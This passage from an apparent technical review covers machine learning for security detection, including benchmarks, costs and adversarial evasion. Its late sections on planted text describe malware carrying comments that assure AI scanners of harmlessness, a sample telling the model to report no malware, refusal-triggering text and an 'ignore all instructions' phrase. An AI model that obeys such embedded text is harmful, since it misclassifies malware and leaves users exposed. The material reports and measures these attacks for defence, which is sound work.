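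These test results mix several kinds of failure, and only some of them are failures of reading. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that machine learning handles unstructured data poorly.

*CyberSOCEval*, by Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, has 588 multiple-choice questions on 45 threat reports. Models available at the time answered 43–53% correctly, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. Each question has up to six options, several of which may be right, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no others. A model that judged each of six options independently with 88% accuracy would score 46%. The models' scores are therefore compatible with reading the reports fairly well.

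Deason and colleagues also tested the models on images of the report pages. Every model did better with extracted text, typically by 5–10 points, so that part of the shortfall came from difficulty reading the words in the images. Reasoning models had no large advantage, which the researchers attribute to a lack of training on security problems.

The most direct evidence on current models comes from an experiment in *A SoK for SoCs* that inserted details of an invented victim, such as names, e-mail addresses and machine names, into real incident reports of about 5,400 words each. A model had to find these details without removing the attacker's machine names and addresses, which look the same. Told to put privacy first, Claude Opus 4.8 found all 92 inserted values in the four test reports with one false positive. GPT-5.5 found 91 but also removed 50 values that identified nobody. The task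 requires a model to keep track of which machines belong to the victim and which to the attacker over a long text, and at least one model did this almost perfectly in this test.

The same study's low recall on indicators, mentioned earlier, was measured on sandbox recordings with thousands of file, registry and network events, not on prose. A report had about 33 labelled indicators on average, many of them nearly identical paths produced by one behaviour, and the models returned about ten. They tended to choose values that looked suspicious and to overlook ordinary-looking ones, such as files in a legitimate program's folder that the malware had changed. To find such a file, a model has to trace which process changed it.

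Claims that go beyond the evidence are a harder problem to fix. In another experiment, the models received an analyst's findings and had to link each tool to its techniques and file hashes. GPT-5.5 found all 38 correct links but proposed 67 in total. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 proposed 73. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 48 and missed four of the correct ones. An incorrect link would be like recording that Slate Heron, the group in the invented paragraph, used google.com to deliver malware.

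*CyberThreat-Eval* describes a model that reported a commit ID, which identifies one change to a program's source code, as the hash of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 hexadecimal digits, so telling them apart requires the surrounding text or an outside database. Most of the extracted indicators were correct, with a precision of 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for o3-mini.

Sometimes the necessary context is not in the report. If the vendor had not mentioned the name Copper Finch, even a careful reader could not have connected it with Slate Heron. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, argue that the main obstacle is scattered and changing evidence, more than general faults of language models such as inventing facts. That explanation fits the problem of group names well, but it fits the unsupported links less well,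 because there the models had all the information they needed.

Reports can also be unclear to any reader. Mezzi and colleagues give the example of a report on the group APT37 in which one passage indicates that the attackers got in through phishing links and another suggests that their method of entry is unknown. Deason and colleagues considered adding an extraction task to their benchmark, but they had trouble agreeing on a set of categories and found that the right answer was partly subjective.

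### From a report to a working rule

In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can turn reports into detection rules. They carried out attacks on Linux machines and in Microsoft's cloud, based on 37 public reports and reference documents, and recorded the logs. A model then had to find the relevant report, search the logs and write a rule that caught the attack. Rule quality made up 65% of the score, and intermediate steps made up the rest.

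Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 16 model configurations, scoring 0.637 out of 1. It earned about 57% of the points available for the rule itself. GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort named the techniques most accurately, scoring 0.62 for overlap with the correct list, but came ninth overall. Naming a technique correctly evidently isn't enough to write a good rule, which also requires knowing what it looks like in a particular company's logs.

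Microsoft later added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the top score rose to 0.685. The improvement on these 50 tasks is modest, given that the earlier scores had standard errors of up to 0.04. Stronger models have come out since.

### Judging whether a message is phishing

Classical text classifiers count the words in a message, give each word a weight learned from labelled examples, and add up the weights. Words such as "verify", "suspended" and "urgent" raise the phishing score. These classifiers are fast, and a company can set the threshold to match the false positive rate it will accept. A language model can instead assess what the sender is asking the reader to do.

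Suppose Anna, from the log example, receives this message: "Hi Anna, our supplier has changed banks. Please pay this month's invoice to the account below. Thanks, Mark." It has no link, no attachment and no spelling mistakes, and few of its words would have much weight. A language model can recognise the request to pay into a new account as a common kind of fraud.

This should make language models better at handling new campaigns. Weights learned from fake bank notices help little against fake job offers, but both kinds of message are meant to get the reader to hand over money or personal details. The drawback is that honest messages can contain the same requests, for example when a supplier changes banks or a website sends a link for resetting a password.

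Tests on public e-mail collections can hide this difference. Researchers often take legitimate messages from the mailboxes of Enron, an energy company whose internal e-mail became public after its collapse, and phishing messages from another source. A word-counting classifier can then score very well by recognising the vocabulary of Enron's staff, which would be no help at another company.

Testing on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate messages also hides the effect of a low base rate. In such a test, a detector that catches 99% of phishing with a 1% false positive rate is more accurate than one that catches 95% with a 0.1% false positive rate. But in a company where 50 of 50,000 daily messages are phishing, the first detector would catch two more phishing messages a day than the second and wrongly stop about 450 more legitimate ones.

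### When attackers write with AI

Deason and colleagues note that language models can write convincing phishing messages, including in languages the attacker doesn't speak. This makes bad spelling and awkward grammar much weaker clues for classifiers that learned to rely on them and for people trained to look for them.

Attackers can also send every recipient a different message. Many mail filters compare new messages with known phishing or look for many similar messages arriving at once. Neither method works well if a language model rewrites the text each time and adds the name of the recipient's manager or a current project.

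Detecting AI-written text would not solve this. Many honest employees also use AI to write e-mails, so a filter that flagged such text would stop a lot of ordinary mail. Attackers can also still write messages by hand.

Even an attacker who writes perfect prose has to send the message from somewhere and get the recipient to do something. A filter can check whether the sender's address is new, where a link leads, and whether the request fits earlier messages from the same person. The message to Anna might be word for word what the real Mark would write, so no text classifier could tell whether he sent it. Comparing the account number with the one on the supplier's earlier invoices would show whether the bank details had changed, and a phone call to the supplier would show whether the change was genuine.

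## What it costs to run a model on every file and event

A computer can compare one account number with a supplier's earlier invoices in almost no time. A capable model does far more work per item, and a company has to run its checks on every message, file and log line it handles. Whether the company can afford such a model depends on four costs, which studies often report as a single figure.

Training is the computing that builds the model, and a company pays for it again each time it retrains. Preparing the input turns a raw item into something the model can use, such as a row of features, a sandbox report or decompiled code. Inference is running the trained model on that input. Delay is how long an item waits for its verdict.

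| Cost | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Once per version of the model | FAME: 7 hours on a machine with four graphics chips |
| Preparing the input | For every item, including training examples | OBELISK: 0.26 seconds to extract a file's features, 8.1 seconds to emulate it |
| Inference | For every item the model reads | S1Mal's underlying model: 0.359 seconds per file on a laptop |
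| Delay | For every item that has to wait | OBELISK without filtering: over 4 seconds per file on average |

Adding machines lets a company analyse more files at once, but a file that takes eight seconds to analyse still takes eight seconds. How much this delay matters depends on what the verdict is for. A detector that decides whether a program may open has perhaps a fraction of a second before the user gets annoyed. If the alert goes to an analyst who will read it twenty minutes later, a few seconds' delay is harmless.

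### The argument that advanced models cost too much

The usual argument against using advanced models for detection is that running one on every item costs too much. The total cost is N × c, where N is the number of items and c is the cost of judging one. N is huge and can't be reduced, because the attack might be in any item, and c is fixed by the size of the model. According to this argument, a company has to settle for something simpler.

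Chagna and Goldschmidt write that most language models take one to five seconds to process a log session, while real-time security work requires less than 100 milliseconds. They propose a small model with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained to imitate one with 3 billion. On a single graphics card, it processes a 500-line session in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, compared with two to five seconds for the larger model, and they estimate that processing a typical organisation's daily logs costs $10 to $50. The small model is still slower than their limit, though that limit seems too strict for alerts that people will read. They chose not to report its detection scores, so their figures are evidence only about speed.

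The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion that it rules out advanced models assumes that N is huge, that c is fixed, and that a model has to read everything.

### What 712,195 log lines cost

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed price comparison, covering two ways of judging the test lines of BGL, the supercomputer log. Providers of large language models charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Each prompt contained 500 tokens of instructions, 96 example lines and the line to be judged, or 4,652 tokens in all. Judging all 712,195 lines therefore takes about 3.3 billion input tokens. The model's answers, at ten tokens each, add only 7 million.

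At April 2026 prices, this would have cost $10,047 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $837 with GPT-5-mini. FAME, their system of small local models, cost $10.23 and detected anomalies about as well on this log.

The $10.23 covers seven hours of training and 0.6 hours of inference on a machine rented at $1.34 an hour, plus five cents for one call to a large model during set-up. The model doesn't need retraining for every batch of logs, so the running cost for these lines was about $0.80, or about $1.15 per million lines, compared with about $14,100 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

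However, the figure excludes the cost of having people label 53,287 lines. At an assumed ten seconds a line, that would take about 148 hours and cost far more than the computing. FAME's F1 was only 0.6 points lower with at most 25 labels per template, or 22,711 in total. The prompted models need labels too, but mainly to find at least one example of each kind of anomaly.

The prices for the large models are also higher than a company would have to pay. About 4,600 of the 4,652 tokens are the same in every prompt. Providers cache this repeated opening for a short time and charge less to reuse it. For cached tokens, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price on older models such as Sonnet 4.6 and a twentieth on Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI charges a tenth on its GPT-6 models.

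The table applies these rates to the same job. The base prices for Sonnet 5.5 come from Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026), a summary on a commercial blog. The price for Sonnet 4.6 is inferred from Wang and colleagues' total.

| Model | Every token at full price | With a cached prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $10,047 | $1,180 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $6,700 | $460 |
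| GPT-6 Astra | $33,500 | $3,940 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $6,700 | $790 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $335 | $39 |

These estimates assume that every model splits the text into the same number of tokens and answers in ten tokens. A model that reasoned for 200 tokens before each answer would raise Luna's bill from $39 to about $110. Wang and colleagues didn't test the newer models on this log, so Luna might detect less than Sonnet 4.6 did.

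A company that can wait for answers could pay even less. OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6 Astra for batch jobs, which return answers later, and Anthropic's batch discount applies on top of caching. At batch prices, this job would cost about $230 with Sonnet 5.5. The delay might be acceptable for a nightly review of old logs, but not for a detector that is supposed to stop an intruder.

Caching and a cheaper model, Luna, together cut the bill from $10,047 to $39 within one year, a factor of more than 250. The $39 is still about 50 times FAME's $0.80. Whether the difference matters depends on the volume. For a million lines a day, Luna would cost about $55. FAME's rented machine would cost $32, since it must run around the clock to judge lines as they arrive, although a smaller machine would probably be enough for so few. At 28 million lines a day, about the most this machine can handle, FAME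 still costs $32 while Luna costs about $1,550.

### How large the volume is

The largest operators have enormous volumes, such as the 120 to 200 million log lines an hour cited for Alibaba's cloud. To keep up with that, FAME would need 103 to 171 of its machines, at about $140 to $230 an hour. Luna with a cached prompt would cost $6,600 to $11,100 an hour, and Sonnet 4.6 at full price would cost at least $1.7 million an hour. The argument from cost clearly holds for Sonnet 4.6 at this volume, at least for the way Wang and colleagues prompted it.

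Few companies are that large, and the volume also depends on where the detector runs. A central service that receives every file from every customer might classify millions a day. A detector on one employee's laptop classifies only the programs that arrive there, using the laptop's own processor.

Many items are also repeats. When a software update reaches 5,000 laptops, the company needs one verdict on the file and 5,000 lookups of its hash. Log lines repeat too, although changing values such as times and addresses make exact matches rarer. Sending 50 lines in one prompt would spread the cost of the instructions and examples over all of them, reducing Luna's $39 to about $7. But the model might then confuse one line with another, so a company would have to test whether detection suffers.

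### Smaller and compressed models

Li and colleagues found that detectors of similar accuracy can need very different amounts of computing. On three public logs, fine-tuned DeBERTa averaged an F1 of 98.3, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B, which is roughly eighteen times larger by their measure, averaged 99.2.

Quantization, a form of compression, also saves memory and lets a model run on weaker hardware. It rounds the model's parameters, which are usually stored as 16-bit numbers, to eight, five or four bits. This changes the model's outputs slightly, which can matter a lot in a detector with a strict threshold.

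*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* reports results for CLM-8B, the model underlying S1Mal, on 1,013 test files, run on a workstation and on a laptop with an ordinary gaming graphics card. The 16-bit version doesn't fit into the laptop's 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the laptop ran a 5-bit version. Both machines used the classifier on the model's internal representation, with the same threshold.

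| Machine and version | Seconds per file | AUC | Malware caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 16-bit | 0.114 | 0.992 | 90.33% | 1.94% |
| Workstation, 5-bit | 0.112 | 0.986 | 60.40% | 0.43% |
| Laptop, 5-bit | 0.359 | 0.983 | 52.19% | 0.22% |

The full S1Mal, which also includes the 32 questions about behaviour, took 1.013 seconds per file on the laptop. That is fast enough for one person's machine, and about twelve such laptops could classify a million files a day. The million files would use a negligible amount of electricity, about 22 kilowatt-hours. The times start from a finished text description of each file, so extracting the facts and decompiling the code take additional time.

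Detection fell from 90.33% to 52.19% after compression, but the AUC hardly moved, so the compressed model still ranks most malware above most harmless files. Detection fell because nearly all scores moved towards "benign" while the threshold stayed where it was. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, a piece of malware scored 0.93 before compression, and the highest-scoring harmless files scored around 0.91. If compression lowers all these scores by 0.07, the malware drops to 0.86 and gets through, and the harmless files no longer cause false alarms. The reported false-alarm rate also fell, from the equivalent of nine of the 465 harmless files to one.

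To fix this, the company can refit the threshold by running the compressed model on harmless files that were not used in training and picking the threshold that gives the FPR it wants. Running the 2,785 harmless files that the researchers used to set their 1% threshold would take the laptop about 17 minutes. A threshold for 0.1% needs far more files and would take several hours. Refitting would probably not recover all of the lost detection, because the AUC also fell slightly, and a small fall in AUC can accompany a larger loss in detection at low false positive rates.

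The workstation results show that compression caused most of the drop and the change of machine caused a smaller part. Using more bits didn't reliably help, since on the laptop a 6-bit version caught 50.55% and a 4-bit version caught 53.28%. The researchers conclude that each type of machine needs its own threshold. A company with three generations of laptops would therefore have to maintain three thresholds and check them after every update to the software that runs the model.

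Li and colleagues found no such problem in logs. A fine-tuned Llama2-7B had an average F1 of 98.9 at 16 bits and 99.0 at both eight and four. This is compatible with the S1Mal result, because S1Mal's threshold sits among the highest-scoring harmless files, where a slight shift in scores changes many verdicts. The log models chose between "normal" and "abnormal", and most lines in these public logs are probably so clearly one or the other that such a shift has little effect.

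Another way to fit a model onto a laptop, besides compressing a larger one, is to train a classifier on the internal representations of a smaller general model. In the S1Mal study, one such classifier, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, reached an AUC of 0.995 and took 0.205 seconds per file. On these 1,013 files, it was faster than the compressed CLM-8B and ranked files at least as well as the uncompressed version.

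### Sending only the hard cases to the expensive stage

A staged pipeline doesn't have to run its most computationally demanding model on every file. Ponte and colleagues measured how much computation this saves in their OBELISK study of September 2026. OBELISK checks a file against signatures, scores it with boosted trees on EMBER features, and then runs it in an emulator, a program that imitates Windows. A neural network called Nebula classifies the file from the emulator's report on what it did.

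Preparing a file for the model takes much longer than scoring it. Extracting the features takes about 0.26 seconds per file, and emulating a file takes about 8.1 seconds. At a million files a day, extraction would need about 3 machines running around the clock and emulation about 94, if each machine worked on one file at a time. A large server can process several files at once, so the real number of machines would be smaller, but emulation would still need about 30 times as much capacity as extraction. These figures assume that files arrive evenly through the day, and a company would need more machines for busy hours.

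If the trees pass on a share f of the files that reach them, the average time per file is roughly

average time = 0.26 + f × 8.1 seconds

With only an upper threshold, every harmless file goes to the emulator. This version averaged over four seconds per file in OBELISK's tests, but nearly half of the test files were malware, which the early stages usually stopped. In a company where almost every file is harmless, f would be close to 1 unless an allowlist recognised many of them. With f close to 1, the average would be more than eight seconds, and a million files would need about 97 machines.

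The lower threshold, δ, lets harmless files leave early. If 5% of files remain undecided, the average time per file falls to 0.67 seconds, and about 8 machines can handle a million files. Ponte and colleagues measured a larger saving, with most filtered versions running about ten times faster than the unfiltered one.

Filtering also shortens training. Without it, training took more than 100 hours, mostly to prepare data. Nebula needs an emulator report for every training file, and producing 67,611 reports one after another, at 8.1 seconds each, would take about 150 hours. In the most heavily filtered version, Nebula was trained only on files for which the trees gave uncertain predictions. That left 3,373 reports, which take less than eight hours to produce.

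Sending fewer files to the emulator hardly reduced detection. The most heavily filtered version caught about 96% of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The share caught even rose as fewer files went to the emulator, because Nebula is less accurate than the trees. The argument about computation is usually based on the assumption that the model that needs more of it is better, which wasn't true in this pipeline. The emulator may be part of the reason, since a full virtual machine would record more of what a program does, though it would also need more computation per file. Ponte and colleagues also left out files that crashed the emulator, which a real product would have to classify.

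### What filtering loses under attack

The savings come with weaker protection against attackers who alter their files to fool the early stages. Ponte and colleagues used several methods to add harmless-looking content to 700 malware files and tested them against each version of the pipeline. The version without a lower threshold was the hardest to fool in almost all tests. The versions that filtered both the training data and the incoming files were the easiest.

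This happens partly because an attacker can alter a file until its score falls below the lower threshold, δ, so that it never reaches the emulator. The other reason is that a Nebula model trained on 3,373 reports detected almost none of the altered files that did reach it. A δ of about 0.003, a tenth of the highest value, was a better compromise. At that setting, filtering the training data reduced detection of altered malware by less than 10% on average. Ponte and colleagues recommend omitting the lower threshold for companies that can accept several seconds per file.

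Signature matching, the stage that needed the least computing, was also an important part of the defence. In the unfiltered version, it stopped about 75% of the altered files while the attacker didn't know the signatures, but only about 25% once the attacker did. Signature files are often stored on users' machines, where an attacker can extract them.

Attacks also slow the pipeline. Added content makes files larger, so extracting features takes longer, and files that the trees can't classify confidently go on to the emulator. An attacker who sent 100,000 such files a day would occupy another nine machines. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload the emulator deliberately. None of their attacks targeted the emulator or Nebula, so a more determined attacker would probably do better than these attacks did.

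### Staged pipelines for logs and alerts

The same design works for logs. Wang and colleagues describe AdaptiveLog, in which a small model handles the lines it is confident about and sends the rest to a large language model. If it sent on 2% of the BGL test lines, Sonnet 5.5 with a cached prompt would cost about $9 instead of $460. Wang and colleagues object that sending even a small share of lines to an outside provider may be unacceptable for companies that must keep their logs in-house. Such a company could run the large model on its own machines, but it would have to buy or rent the hardware.

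A large model costs least when it only investigates alerts from a detector that raises few of them. The supercomputing centre in the earlier example had 13,764 alerts a day left after automatic blocking. If a model used 20,000 input tokens to investigate each one, GPT-6 Sol would cost about $550 a day at full price, which is probably less than the centre pays its team of nine. The main question is then whether the model closes alerts about real attacks by mistake.

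A later stage can't catch threats that an earlier one wrongly clears. How much a company can save therefore depends on how reliably its cheaper early stage recognises harmless items, and attackers have an incentive to make that stage unreliable.

### Provenance graphs

A detector that works on provenance graphs has to build the graph before it can detect anything. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors on data from customers of the Chinese technology company Tencent, and measured how long training and testing took on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres. For all five, the time grew in proportion to the number of nodes and connections in the graph. Processing therefore takes about twice as long if a machine is twice as busy or the graph covers two days instead of one.

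The differences between the detectors were much larger, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The fastest, Flash, took 33.65 seconds to train on a graph of about a million elements and 4.33 seconds to analyze one of more than 600,000. These times exclude preparing the data and building the graph, so they are a poor guide to how long an attack would go unnoticed.

The data come from two services, one for about 5,000 Windows computers and one for about 10,000 Linux servers. If each of the 15,000 machines needed its own model and a graph of that size, training Flash once for all of them would occupy one A100 for about six days. Retraining every day would need six A100s, or six hundred for a detector that is a hundred times slower. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues consider maintaining a separate detector on every machine unaffordable. Sharing one model among many machines would solve this, but the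 detectors they tested usually did worse on machines other than the one they were trained on.

The size of the graph also depends on what counts as a node, a choice that published tests seldom discuss. One test graph has 24,623 nodes if every combination of network address and port is a node, but only 4,463 if nodes are defined by destination address alone. The smaller graph is faster to process but merges connections that might differ in important ways, such as an ordinary web connection and a hidden control channel to the same server. The choice also affected detection, slightly for some detectors and strongly for others.

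### Cutting the input short

Giving the model only part of an item also saves computing. This is sometimes unavoidable because every model has a limit on how much text it can take at once. Wang and colleagues couldn't put all their labelled lines into the prompt because the examples alone would have exceeded two million tokens.

Shortening a detector's input can remove evidence, and the effect depends on how the detector uses the input. S1Mal's descriptions of files contain at most 7,680 tokens, so they leave out most of the code of a large program. When the researchers reduced the limit to 2,048 tokens, the AUC of the 32 questions about behaviour fell by about 0.05. The classifier on the model's internal representation had no measurable loss, probably because the same evidence appears in several parts of the description. A company using only that classifier could therefore save time by shortening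 the input, but analysts would lose some of the answers that explain a verdict.

When a file's description exceeds the model's limit, S1Mal marks the file as over the limit and gives it no score, rather than cutting the description to fit. This is more transparent than judging half a file without telling anyone, but the company then needs a rule for unscored files. Blocking them stops legitimate software, passing them gives attackers an obvious way in, and sending them to an analyst takes up the analyst's time.

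In OBELISK, an emulator spends about eight seconds on each file, and Nebula then reads at most 512 tokens of the cleaned-up report. Sandboxes also usually stop a program after a fixed time to save computing. If malware waits long enough before it acts, the report contains nothing suspicious, so reading more of it would not help.

### Retraining

A company also has to pay some of these costs again when the data change. Retraining FAME costs little, since seven hours of training cost $9.38 and even weekly retraining would come to less than $500 a year. Labeling the new data costs more. If a software update added 200 message templates, people would have to label up to 100 lines for each, or 20,000 lines in all. That would take about 56 hours at ten seconds a line, though the actual time would be lower because many new templates would have far fewer than 100 lines.

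A company that keeps its old emulator reports can reuse them when it retrains a file detector, so it only has to emulate the new files. Emulating 5,000 files one at a time would take about 11 hours. The company would have to produce the old reports again only if it changed the emulator or what the emulator records. Each new model also needs a new threshold, since its scores won't match the old model's.

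Deciding when to retrain is harder than paying for it. FAME can't detect important changes in its logs by itself, because it stops parsing them into templates once it is running. Wang and colleagues rely on a person to notice a major change, such as a software upgrade that brings new kinds of failure, and repeat the whole set-up. Until then, the detector keeps classifying new logs by the old categories.

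## When the attacker writes the input

Retraining corrects for changes in the input that are unrelated to the detector, but it helps less when an attacker changes the input to avoid detection. Attackers control part of the evidence that the detector uses. The author of invoice.exe chooses every byte of the file, a phishing sender chooses every word of the message, and a person guessing passwords chooses the user names that the server records in its log.

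### Errors that someone has searched for

A published error rate measures how a detector performs on items that nobody picked to fool it. Suppose a static model misses 5% of new malware, and an attacker who has a copy of the model makes 20 versions of a program and needs only one to pass. If the versions passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real versions resemble each other, which lowers the chance. But an attacker who uses each verdict to choose the next change can do much better, as EXE-Bench's automated search did against MalConv.

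Concept drift, the change over time in what malicious and harmless data look like, would happen even if no detector existed, because software companies release new versions, servers log new messages, and criminals think up new frauds. Retraining on newer examples usually helps, but an attacker can also respond to the retrained model.

Ageing and evasion overlap in practice, because a malware author who rewrites a program to escape signatures also makes it newer. Ponte and colleagues separated them by attacking only files from the period that the models had trained on, so ageing can't explain those losses. The S1Mal detector's detection rate held steady over nine months of new malware but fell sharply when researchers added misleading text to the same kind of files.

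### What can change without changing the attack

Much of an unstructured input has no effect on what the input does. Invoice.exe must open and encrypt documents, but it can also hold images, text and spare bytes that play no part in this. A computer skips the comments that programmers write for each other in a script. The message asking Anna to pay a supplier's new account could be worded in many other ways and still work.

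A thief has less freedom to alter fixed fields, since the account number has to be one that the thief controls. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also argues that the measurements used by network traffic detectors constrain each other so tightly that many attacks from the research literature would be hard to carry out.

A detector can ignore the parts of its input that an attacker controls, but those parts often contain useful evidence, so this safer design scores worse in tests without an attacker. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* reports that restoring fields the researchers had left out because attackers control them raised the AUC by 0.055 for the 32 behaviour questions and by 0.097 for the single direct question.

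### Planted text in S1Mal's test

To measure the effect of misleading text, the S1Mal researchers added passages from a set of 14 to the descriptions that the model reads. Some passages addressed the analyst, some claimed that the file was harmless, and some supplied false evidence. The researchers kept all the detectors at the thresholds they had set for a 1% false positive rate.

| What produces the score | Malware caught, clean | With planted text | With text and a warning line | Harmless files flagged, with planted text |
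|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question: is this malware? | 6.50% | 0.00% | – | – |
| 32 questions and boosted trees | 59.50% | 1.50% | – | – |
| Classifier on the internal representation | 88.00% | 72.00% | 33.00% | 23.26% |
| S1Mal (questions and representation) | 89.50% | 52.00% | 28.00% | 9.30% |

CLM-8B, the model inside S1Mal, only assigns probabilities and does not follow instructions, so the planted text worked as false evidence.

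The text shifted 70.50% of the answers to the direct question towards "benign", but only 11.05% of the answers about behaviour, since a general claim that a program is harmless has no bearing on whether it records keystrokes. That was still three or four of the 32 answers per file. The boosted trees had trained only on clean answers, and these small shifts together pushed nearly all the malware below the threshold.

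The classifier on the internal representation held up best, but partly because it had apparently come to treat the odd text as a sign of malware. It flagged 23.26% of the harmless files that contained the text. S1Mal combines the two kinds of evidence, so the answers about behaviour lowered its scores for malware and harmless files alike. The percentages fit a sample of only 43 harmless files, of which the classifier flagged ten and S1Mal four, so the difference could be due to chance.

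The warning line came from a filter that looks for text addressed to an analyst and adds a note to the description. The filter recognised all 14 planted passages and ignored all ten harmless strings that the researchers tried. On ordinary development files, however, it added the note to 16.67% of the harmless ones and 2.00% of the malware. The trained classifiers therefore treated the note as a sign that a file was harmless, and detection fell further. The filter may have flagged more harmless programs partly because their descriptions were longer, which gave it more text to match by accident.

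The researchers recommend showing the warning to the analyst and keeping it out of the model's input. That avoids the damage, but a warning that appears on one in six harmless files would be useless as an alert by itself. Training on examples of both classes that contain planted text might work better, but the study did not try it.

A filter for suspicious text would also miss simpler changes. In another test on 111 malicious files, the researchers lengthened the descriptions with ordinary harmless content that made no claims. With 25% added, S1Mal's detection rate fell from 90.99% to 63.06%, and the rate for the classifier on the internal representation fell from 88.29% to 50.45%. Detection fell this much even though few individual answers changed, because many scores had been close to the threshold.

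### Malware that carries text for AI scanners

Attackers have started to try this outside the laboratory, mostly against language models that follow instructions. In this technique, called prompt injection, the attacker puts text in the material a model is reading, and the model may mistake it for an instruction from its user. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) explains that today's language models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content.

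*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI tools, collected by the security company Cisco Talos between January 2025 and July 2026. FRUITSHELL, the earliest of the four malware families, is a short script that gives an attacker remote access and contains a comment assuring AI tools that it is harmless. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

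Other attempts failed, including one described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). An unfinished program called Skynet, uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025, contained text telling the model analyzing it to report that it had found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both since superseded, did not follow the instruction and continued the analysis.

The largest measurement is in Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026). In March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform that contained thousands of lines of comments meant to reassure AI reviewers. It then added similar comments to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts and asked seven models to judge them. Average detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file. When the comments made up more than a quarter, detection rose to about 98%, because the models treated so much reassurance as a sign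 of fraud.

The reported drop probably has more to do with file size than with the comments. A third of the scripts were larger than three megabytes, and the models caught only 17.6% of those with no added text. A few comments are always a tiny share of a file that large, so the group where comments make up under 1% of the file contains a disproportionate number of scripts that the models were already missing. On the same scripts, the seven models' average detection rate was about 67% with 20 added comments and 68% without. One of the cheaper models did fall from 90% to 67%, while the three strongest stayed level or rose slightly. The more serious finding is that the models missed most of the large scripts, regardless of the comments.

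Some attackers try to make a model refuse to analyze their code instead of misclassifying it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware that opens with text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently so that a model will stop reading. ESET found a similar comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine.

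The harm from a refusal depends on how the product treats files without a verdict, as with files whose descriptions are too long for S1Mal. Schneier notes that conventional checks on code and behaviour still work on such files. In Cloudflare's test, some of the strongest models refused or gave garbled answers when a script contained 1,000 comments, even without an attempt to provoke a refusal.

Attackers also use the same idea in e-mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant.

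These incidents are good evidence that attackers expect AI scanners. They are weaker evidence that the text fools them, since the success rates come from researchers testing samples on models, not from attacks that got through. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads a script, which takes almost no extra work. This doesn't work for e-mail, because the model has to judge the text itself.

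### Certified defences

Filters and better training may stop known tricks, but new ones may get past them. A certified detector comes with a mathematical proof that its verdict will stay the same if an attacker changes the input by no more than a stated amount, called the radius. The proof covers every change within the radius, including ones nobody has thought of.

One design cuts a file into chunks, classifies each separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose it classifies ten of a file's 12 chunks as malicious and two as benign. Each chunk an attacker alters can change at most one vote. Altering any three chunks leaves a majority of at least 7 to 5, so the verdict cannot change, but altering four could produce a tie.

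Another design, randomised smoothing, makes many randomly altered copies of the file, for example by deleting some of its bytes, then classifies each copy and takes a vote. The guarantee depends on the share of "malicious" votes among all possible copies, which the detector has to estimate from a sample. If all 50 copies in a sample get a "malicious" verdict, the lower bound on the true share is only about 93%, at 95% confidence. Raising that bound to 99% takes about 380 unanimous copies. A higher share usually gives the guarantee a larger radius.

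Ponte and colleagues' smoothed neural networks took seconds per file because they had to process each program hundreds of times. The chunk-based versions need far fewer evaluations, and one based on BBDnn took about 0.01 seconds. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) reduce computing time by extracting a program's 2,381 EMBER features and making 50 altered copies of that row of numbers, so software has to parse the file only once. However, their guarantee covers changes to the features, and a small edit to a file can change many features at once.

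All these guarantees cover only whether a verdict is stable, not whether it is right, so a detector that misses a piece of malware can be certified to keep missing it. The radius is also small. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) notes that certificates based on deleting bytes are meaningful only against small edits. The heavier attacks in EXE-Bench inserted megabytes. In that benchmark, the fast chunk-based BBDnn scored 0.58 under attack and the ordinary version 0.79.

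Certification also restricts changes to the decision rule. Ponte and colleagues kept the majority vote because changing it might have invalidated the proofs, so a company can't simply raise the threshold to cut false alarms.

### Do real attackers work like this?

Most research attacks assume more skill and access than criminals may need. Many use gradients, calculations from inside a model that indicate which changes to an input would lower its score fastest. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case in which an attacker had used gradients.

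The researchers then asked a security company for the cases that its phishing-page detector, a deep-learning system in live use, had been unsure about. There were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. The vast majority differed from anything in the training data, which suggests drift more than deliberate evasion. In a small number of the others, the researchers found simple tricks that had been around for decades.

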